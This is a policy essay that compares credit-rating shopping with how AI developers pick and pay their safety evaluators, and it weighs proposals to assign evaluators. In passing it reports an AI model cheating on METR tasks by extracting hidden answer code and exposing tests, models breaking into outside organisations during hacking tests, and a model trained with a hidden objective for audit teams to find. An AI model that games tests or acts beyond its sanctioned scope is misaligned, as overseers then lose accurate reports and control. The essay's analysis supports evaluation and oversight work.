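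Insurers, rating agencies and others wrote about 90 pages of objections to the proposed vetting of agencies (Hilton, 2026, *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*). In August 2026 the NAIC asked its staff to revise the plan with the accounting firm PwC.

### Modellers that the regulators hired

The NAIC has tried a more direct approach before. After the 2008 crisis, downgrades of mortgage bonds sharply increased the capital that insurers needed. The NAIC stopped using ratings for these bonds and instead hired asset managers to estimate losses on them. From 2009 PIMCO did this for bonds backed by home loans, and from 2010 BlackRock did it for bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Because the NAIC chose the modeller, insurers could no longer improve a bond's designation by finding a more generous agency.

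Under the new rules, the capital charge also depended on the value at which the insurer carried the bond on its books. As a simplified example, suppose a bond has a face value of $100 and the modeller expects it to lose $30. An insurer that has written the bond down to $65 expects to recover $70, so the bond qualifies for the lowest capital charge. But the bond might lose $50 in a bad recession, leaving the insurer $15 short. Capital is supposed to cover losses beyond the expected amount, but this method required almost no capital for them.

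Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the change effectively eliminated capital requirements for these mortgage bonds and saved insurers more than $18 billion in capital when it took effect. Insurers then became less likely to sell their poorly rated mortgage bonds.

The regulators had stopped insurers from choosing their assessor, but had also written a lenient formula for converting assessments into capital requirements. Insurers could therefore hold too little capital even if PIMCO and BlackRock estimated losses accurately. Private loans would be harder to assess this way, because their terms often differ from loan to loan and a modeller cannot cover thousands of them with the same data.

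## How AI developers choose and pay their evaluators

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also let a few outside organizations run tests before release, and each developer chooses which ones. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded an institute to promote safety audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

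A developer has less to gain from a lenient evaluator than a bond issuer has from a lenient rating agency. An insurer's capital charge depends on a bond's grade, but customers can generally still use an AI model that did badly on a safety test. This is starting to change as several US states give outside audits legal weight.

### The terms on which outsiders get in

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and may publish only what OpenAI has approved in writing, after a review that OpenAI describes as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

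The sample contract treats the tester's own work as confidential, along with anything an unreleased model produced. If a tester found something alarming in a model that OpenAI then shelved, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. A rating agency is in a similar position when an issuer rejects its preliminary view. Another extract ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

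The flat payment, which Bolton and colleagues recommended for rating agencies, removes the most direct reason to please the client. But testers still hope for repeat work, because developers release several models a year and a tester they stop inviting loses its early access as well as its fee.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It relies on donations, counts the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a little more from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. But it accepts a large amount of free model use from the companies it studies, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

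OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on its June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the report. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

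METR made a similar arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

METR may publish findings based only on public information without asking permission. Anyone with an account can also test a released model, so AI has a working equivalent of the unsolicited ratings that Rule 17g-5 failed to produce for structured bonds. However, these testers see less than METR did, because OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual guardrails, and ordinary customers get neither.

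Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks to be paid the market price for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

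In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It planned to offer the tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents (Apollo Research, 2026), so some developers may buy both an evaluation and a product from it. Its published conflict-of-interest rules mention grants and investments but not product sales. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders.

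Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking ability of AI models and calls the AI developers its customers. It came to public notice in the summer of 2026, when Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside organizations during testing with Irregular. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a test typically involves thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to examine them by hand. Irregular held back its own report until all the customers concerned had commented publicly.

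A shared evaluator can also spread a mistake. Irregular left a fictional company's name pointing to a real website in one of its tests, and the flaw affected several developers. Three rating agencies had a similar problem when they used the same wrong model of house prices.

Government institutes charge developers no fee, but developers still choose whether to work with them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* noted that developers may give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware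 reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and that every major US developer now took part, though Meta is not among the five developers named above.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers for early access, but it has no customers to consult before it speaks publicly. In 2026, it discovered unsanctioned activity in its own test runs. The Record reported that the institute named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents, and committed to an independent review, and that Irregular's post contained nothing comparable.

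| Evaluator | Who selects it | What changes hands | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer, by granting access | Free model use, no fee | The developer, for anything based on non-public information |
| Apollo Research | The developer | A market-rate fee | Apollo, subject to the client's confidentiality terms |
| Irregular | The developer, as a customer | A fee | Irregular, which waited for its customers to comment first |
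| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, by granting access | Model access; taxpayers fund the work | The institute, for incidents in its own tests |
| CAISI | The developer, by signing an agreement | Model access; taxpayers fund the work | CAISI, within its agreements with developers |

Developers choose the evaluator in every row of the table, whoever pays. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued for giving evaluators more access rather than for changing how they are chosen. It called for "embedded" evaluators who work inside a developer with the same access as an employee. It argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught an incident like the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Embedding would let evaluators see more unfavourable evidence, but a developer that chose its own embedded evaluator could still prefer an accommodating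 one.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of evaluator matters only if competent evaluators can reach different results. Competent AI evaluators can differ by far more than credit rating agencies, whose subordination requirements differ by a few percentage points.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, an estimate of the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its draft submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

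METR then had to decide what a cheated task counts as, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | over 270 hours | none given |

The figures differ so much because few tasks are long enough to test a model this capable. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops the cheated tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. With so little data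 on longer tasks, the fitted curve can then put the horizon almost anywhere.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Issuers always prefer a higher grade, but the figure an AI developer prefers may depend on its purpose. It may like 270 hours in an advertisement and 11.3 hours in a discussion of whether the model needs stricter safeguards. If it could choose its evaluator for each purpose, it could get both figures.

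### Two scores on the same games

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning, had a similar experience with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

A model plays through a "harness", the software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. In July OpenAI had objected to the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose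 from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings were a fairer test because its own products use them.

About five weeks later, ARC Prize tested Astra with its Standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses the developer's features for managing memory. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
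|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. ARC Prize defends both scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

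OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it announced the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figure then circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of about eightfold rather than the almost thirteenfold gap that spread.

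Neither case is an example of shopping, because METR published all three of its horizons and ARC Prize published both sets of scores, with the conditions attached. The ARC Prize case slightly resembles catering, since ARC Prize added a method that a developer had argued for, but it kept the old method and labelled both. The two cases show how much room for shopping there would be if each evaluator used one method and a developer could publish the result it liked.

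### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The closest measured parallel to rating shopping comes from a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points 53%.

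*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, and academic laboratories had none.

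To measure the gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two release candidates of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives about 50 points from 20, though more variants cannot yield a smaller gain.

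Arena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this. It said that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ because their confidence intervals overlapped. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new users voted. It also said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

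If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the published intervals imply, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. The operator is right that fresh votes on the winner remove this excess. Bond ratings have no such correction, since nobody goes back to the losing agencies for a second estimate. But fresh votes don't remove the advantage of picking, out of 27 different variants, the one that Arena's voters prefer. That variant really does score higher on the Arena, but it may be no better elsewhere. Choosing it is partly ordinary product development, whereas in rating shopping the bond stays the same and only the opinion changes.

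Private testing also benefits developers by giving them the questions that users ask their models. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so its results are weak evidence about the live leaderboard.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three per developer. By September 2025, LMArena, as the operator then called itself, had adopted the milder remedy of marking a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.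 Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use.

### Who picks the auditor under the new laws

The table shows the main measures as they stood in early October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who picks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | The developer, from registered or state-designated auditors |
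| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year, for major developers | Presumably the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Relies mainly on disclosure | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | No | The developer, from up to five approved bodies |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, from licensed bodies |
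| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Signatories commit to it, with exceptions | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Presumably the company |

California has the most detailed rules. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, as saying "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Both laws regulate auditors, but despite the headline, neither requires developers to commission an audit.

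According to a guide published on Mondaq, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from January 1, 2029. An auditor may not have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. The auditor must describe deficiencies and the audit's limitations in its report and keep its records for at least ten years.

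SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization (IVO), which the state designates after checking its expertise. An IVO must report each year to the legislature and the responsible state agency on its methods, governance and any funding that bears on its independence. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

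That sentence gives an audit legal value, much as bank and insurance rules gave value to a high credit rating. It is weaker than ratings-based regulation because a court can look at what the audit found. But the developer hires the auditor and, unless the state's rules prevent it, could commission two audits and rely on the more favorable one. The ten-year record-keeping rule may help, because a plaintiff could ask for the other audit. The state must also find ways to accept audits done for similar purposes, after checking for gaps, which saves money and lets developers choose which earlier audit to submit.

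Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and open the registry of auditors during 2027. Mondaq's guide gives both May 1 and December 1 as the date for the registry. Newsom's order also requests recommendations by November 16, 2026 on placing IVOs inside the leading developers and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

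Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Such a rule stops developers from avoiding assessment altogether, as a company can by selling bonds without a rating, but it doesn't stop them from hiring a lenient auditor.

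The federal and Connecticut measures both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act as requiring the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. That reporting duty would at least let the government see an unfavourable audit. Under Connecticut's pilot, the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Newsom signed California's SB 813, which the essay reported as having failed. The signed law gives developers much weaker protection than the version the essay described, which would have shielded them from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

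New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on published safety practices and incident reports. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched and found nobody suitable. The developer appoints the evaluators, though the AI Act separately allows the European Commission to appoint its own experts. The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force.

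### The case for verifiers that developers hire

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, developed the IVO idea as "regulatory markets". In her version, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation.

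As the LawAI essay summarizes it, they argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date as the technology changes. Private verifiers, in their view, are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to find better tests and keep them current. The three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol support part of this argument. If a statute had fixed a limit in hours, regulators would have had to decide whether cheating counts, a question that METR could not settle.

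LawAI objects that developers would usually select and pay the IVO, which gives the IVO a financial reason to go easy on them. LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

Credit ratings offer evidence both for and against competition among evaluators. Competition did make rating agencies adapt quickly, but in structured finance they often adapted to what the arrangers wanted, as S&P did to win back fusion commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) deals. Competition seems to help when agencies compete for reputation, as with Egan-Jones and S&P. If AI developers hired independent verification organizations (IVOs), the IVOs would compete to please the developers unless someone else, such as a customer or a court, cared which IVO had signed off.

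An IVO's licence would mean more than an NRSRO registration. US law bars the SEC from judging ratings, whereas under Hadfield's plan the government would hold verifiers to safety outcomes and could withdraw a licence. This advantage depends on being able to observe the outcomes. Franken's board could hardly have told a good AAA rater from a bad one, even with more than a thousand deals a year. The leading AI developers together release only a few dozen models a year, and the disasters that worry legislators most have not happened. In practice, a licensing agency would have to judge an IVO's methods and reports, which brings back the problem that the government understands the technology less well than the verifiers do.

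AI evaluators also have very few potential clients. If an IVO's only clients were five leading developers that paid it equally, each would supply 20% of its revenue, twice the SEC's limit for rating agencies. The IVO would need at least eleven equal clients to comply, and there may not be eleven developers at the frontier. Kroll and Morningstar needed exemptions from the limit for a similar reason. An IVO that earned most of its income from smaller companies would know less about the models that matter most.

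## Could evaluators be assigned to AI developers?

If a third party picked the evaluator, an AI developer couldn't seek out a lenient one or drop a strict one. Franken's board would have worked this way for structured bonds. The main proposals for AI include only parts of such a system. A complete one would need an accredited pool of evaluators, a rule for matching them with developers, a set fee, access to unreleased models, a report that the developer cannot suppress, and a way to judge each evaluator's record.

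### Which proposals take the choice away

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed independence rules. Lead auditors would own no shares in the companies they audit, people moving between auditors and developers would observe a cooling-off period, and fees would not depend on the findings. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper acknowledges that a fixed fee is not enough and calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, but it does not propose that anyone other than the developer choose the auditor.

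The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations, but each of the largest developers would hire its own. A bill in the New York State Senate would amend the RAISE Act to require a yearly report from an outside verifier, also hired by the developer. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

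Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, wants New York to accredit assessors through an office in its financial regulator. Developers could choose their own assessors only during a transition of about 18 months. She does not specify who would choose afterwards, so her plan could lead to assigned assessors or to a choice among accredited firms.

Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit schemes in finance, health, the environment and other fields in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), and concluded that a regulator or accreditation body, rather than the audited company, should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. In every scheme they surveyed where the company picks and pays the auditor, the auditor already needs accreditation, so accreditation usually accompanies company choice and is no substitute for ending it.

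Supporters' best evidence for assigning evaluators is a two-year randomized trial of environmental auditors. Auditors reported more accurately when they were assigned to firms at random, paid from a common pool rather than by the firms they audited, and had some of their readings rechecked by a second team. The trial tested these changes together, so it supports the whole package but cannot show which part mattered most.

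Others would replace the pool with a single evaluator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private self-regulatory body, supervised by a government agency, whose own staff would test models and audit developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar body with a board of independent experts. The Trump administration was considering a version under the SEC, though according to Claims Journal (2026) it was unclear what assessments it would require. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory review by the government itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

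| Proposal | What the official body would do | Who would pick the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Accredit auditors and inspect their work | The developer, on standard terms |
| FRONTIER Act | License IVOs | The developer |
| Schwab | Accredit assessors | The developer for about 18 months, then unclear |
| Raji and colleagues | Set standards and monitor auditors | A regulator or accreditation body |
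| Thomas | Test and audit with its own staff | Nobody, because there is one evaluator |

### The pool and the matching rule

The pool of evaluators would be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, many of them in government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may require security clearances, which, Thomas notes, foreign nationals cannot get. Lower entry standards would enlarge the pool, but Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warned that competing credentialing bodies might lower their requirements to sell more credentials. Having a single accreditor would avoid that competition.

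Evaluators also specialize. Apollo concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on examining the inside of a model, so a lottery over the whole pool could assign a specialist in deception to judge a biological risk. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes evaluators that generate facts, such as by attacking a model's safeguards, from those that analyse evidence the company supplies. He doubts that the same organization should do both.

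The assigner would therefore have to draw from a separate list for each specialty and name a lead evaluator to combine the results. The FRONTIER Act already lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. In an assigned system, the assigner should also approve the subcontractors, since a developer might otherwise press the lead evaluator to use a friendly subcontractor.

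A pure lottery would also work badly with so few cases. The bill requires at least one report every six months from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If five developers qualified, the minimum would be ten reports a year. With four evaluators in the lottery, each would average 2.5 of those reports but would have a 6% chance of getting none and an 8% chance of getting five or more, which would make it hard to plan hiring. Structured bonds would not have had this problem, because chance differences nearly cancel out over a thousand deals.

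A better rule would assign each developer an evaluator for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and stagger the terms so that the assigner knows well ahead which evaluators will be free. A developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as the evaluator's financial interest in a competitor, and the assigner would rule on the objection.

### Eleven clients

If its clients all pay equal fees, an evaluator needs at least 11 of them to keep each client's share below the SEC's 10% limit. Under a 15% limit, which some other fields use, it would need at least seven. Fees are unlikely to be equal, and if one client paid twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator would need at least 20 clients to stay below 10%.

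Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If an evaluator had five clients that paid it equally, it would have to earn more than half its revenue from other work for each client to account for less than 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest either a higher limit for AI or evaluators that also serve smaller companies.

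The limit also conflicts with having several evaluators. Suppose there were 11 developers, all paying the same fee, and four evaluators with no other business. Every evaluator would need all 11 developers as clients, so every developer would have to pay for four evaluations a year. If each developer bought only one, the market could support only one evaluator.

Assignment makes the limit less important, because a developer that did not choose its evaluator cannot threaten to leave. But the developer could still buy other services from the evaluator, so the assigner should ban or cap those sales. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which car-emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. Such a rule would be a problem for Apollo's plan to sell monitoring tools to developers.

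### A fee, and access that developers can refuse

The assigner could publish a fee schedule, and the developer would owe the fee whatever the report concluded. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a fee that covered a team of ten for each developer would be about $10 million a year. A developer that just met the bill's spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the fee would add only 0.3%. Officials are more likely to set the fee too low to attract good staff than too high for developers to pay.

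Access is a harder problem. Franken's board could have controlled the initial ratings of structured bonds because issuers needed ratings to reach many buyers. An AI developer can release a model without any outside evaluation, except where a law requires one. If access is voluntary, the developer can turn away any evaluator assigned to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should assume the worst about anything a company withholds without justification. But Buck recalls that when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible.

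The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request. Developers could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO's report would have to describe any significant limits on its access.

An assigned system would need the same right and would raise more security concerns. Unreleased models are very valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and a hacker could use one that lacks safeguards. A developer that chooses its evaluator can use only one or two firms it trusts. If four evaluators rotate through a developer, four organizations learn its secrets, and each may later work inside a competitor. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets each side keep its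 data from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

### A report the developer cannot hold back

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the regulator saw it. Egan-Jones's client, by contrast, asked for changes when the firm proposed a BBB+. Schwab also wants to ensure that confidentiality agreements cannot keep findings from regulators.

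The public probably cannot be shown everything, since a full report might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft, and the record would show their objections and the auditor's responses.

Readers of such a summary cannot check the evidence, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. The choice of evaluator therefore matters more than it does for corporate bonds, where an investor can read the company's accounts.

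Under an assigned system, a developer could still hire other firms and advertise their results, as issuers could have bought further ratings under Franken's amendment. This would do little harm if courts, regulators and government buyers relied only on the assigned report.

### Scoring evaluators without defaults

Franken's board would have needed to track defaults on thousands of bonds to tell a good rating agency from a bad one. AI evaluators would be harder to compare, because AI models do not default and the disasters that evaluators try to prevent are rare. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the first would come after about 20 years on average.

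The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless judge IVOs partly by outcomes. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified did not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The rule would apply even if no catastrophe had happened, but the regulator would then have to decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

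Smaller incidents would provide more evidence. The bill defines critical safety incidents to include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours, and the regulator could then check whether the evaluator had warned of the weakness. The incidents of 2026 suggest there would be enough cases to examine. But incidents also depend on how careful the developer is, and an evaluator's record would not show the incidents it helped prevent.

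A second evaluation can be done without waiting for something to go wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. This is easier with AI than with many products because a developer can keep an exact copy of the version it submitted. Suppose one evaluator finds 12 serious flaws, another finds 10, and eight are on both lists. If they searched independently, the first found about 80% of all the serious flaws (8 of the second's 10) and the second about 67% (8 of the first's 12). Both figures are too high if evaluators tend to miss the same flaws. The second evaluator also must not see the first report, or it may agree with it, as S&P and Moody's agreed on AAA tranches.

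Two careful evaluators could report different results for the same model. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending only on the method it used. Whoever assigns the evaluators would have to settle questions such as how to count cheating before comparing their results.

The assigner could test evaluators directly by planting flaws for them to find. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had only the access an ordinary customer gets, did not.

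Planted flaws produce evidence quickly. Suppose a careful evaluator finds 80% of them and a careless one 50%. With the same test strength as in the bond calculation, the number each evaluator must face is

7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36.

An assigner could test evaluators on many planted flaws in one exercise. But evaluators could learn to find planted flaws, which may not resemble real ones, so the assigner would have to keep inventing new kinds. It would need technical staff nearly as good as the evaluators.

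Developers can spoil all these measures by training a model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding marked "canary" items to the test, which later reveal whether a model was trained on them.

### What assignment might cost

Assigning evaluators to developers may sacrifice expertise. An evaluator that has spent years with a developer knows its systems, and a new one may need months to catch up. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on requiring auditors to rotate. One study of rotating the lead accountant found few benefits, though companies corrected more past accounts in the following two years. But an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory and supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Fixed terms of a few years are a compromise between keeping expertise and limiting leniency, and an outgoing evaluator could hand its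 files to its successor.

Assigning evaluators also gives the assigner political power. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies, so any agency in charge of assignment will be subject to political control. It could send strict evaluators to companies the government dislikes and lenient ones to companies it favors. Evaluators would depend on the assigner for nearly all their work, much as they now depend on developers.

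A published schedule would leave little room for favouritism in matching. But an official could still exclude an evaluator by withdrawing its accreditation, so accreditation needs protection too. Thomas would give control of accreditation to the board of a private body. A majority of the board would be independent members serving staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends keeping the writing of safety standards, the testing infrastructure and the evaluations in separate hands. Applying the same principle here would mean having one body accredit evaluators and another match them with developers.

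Evaluators with a guaranteed share of the work may also stop improving their tests. Fathom (2026) expects competition among IVOs to keep their methods rigorous, but competing rating agencies often adapted to what issuers wanted instead. An assigner could reward better tests by assigning more developers to evaluators that find more planted flaws. With so few developers, though, it could adjust shares only in large steps. Going from two assignments to three increases an evaluator's work by 50%, and losing one of two could put a small evaluator out of business.

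This is the best argument for a single public evaluator, which would not need a share of the market. But if its tests were poor, it would have no competitor to reveal the problem.

### Weaker forms that need less law

A regulator could let developers hire their evaluators and assign only a second opinion on some reports. Suppose an evaluator has *n* equal clients and would lose one by reporting honestly. If it softens the report, a second evaluation takes place with probability *p* and exposes it with probability *d*, and it then loses its licence and all its clients. Honesty pays when

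*p* × *d* > 1/*n*.

With an even chance of exposure, the regulator would have to check more than 40% of reports if an evaluator had five clients, but 18% would be enough if it had 11. Because AI evaluators have few clients, occasional checks will not deter them. But at ten reports a year, checking half would take only five repeat evaluations. The estimate assumes that regulators would revoke a licence, which is doubtful when few evaluators could replace the one they remove.

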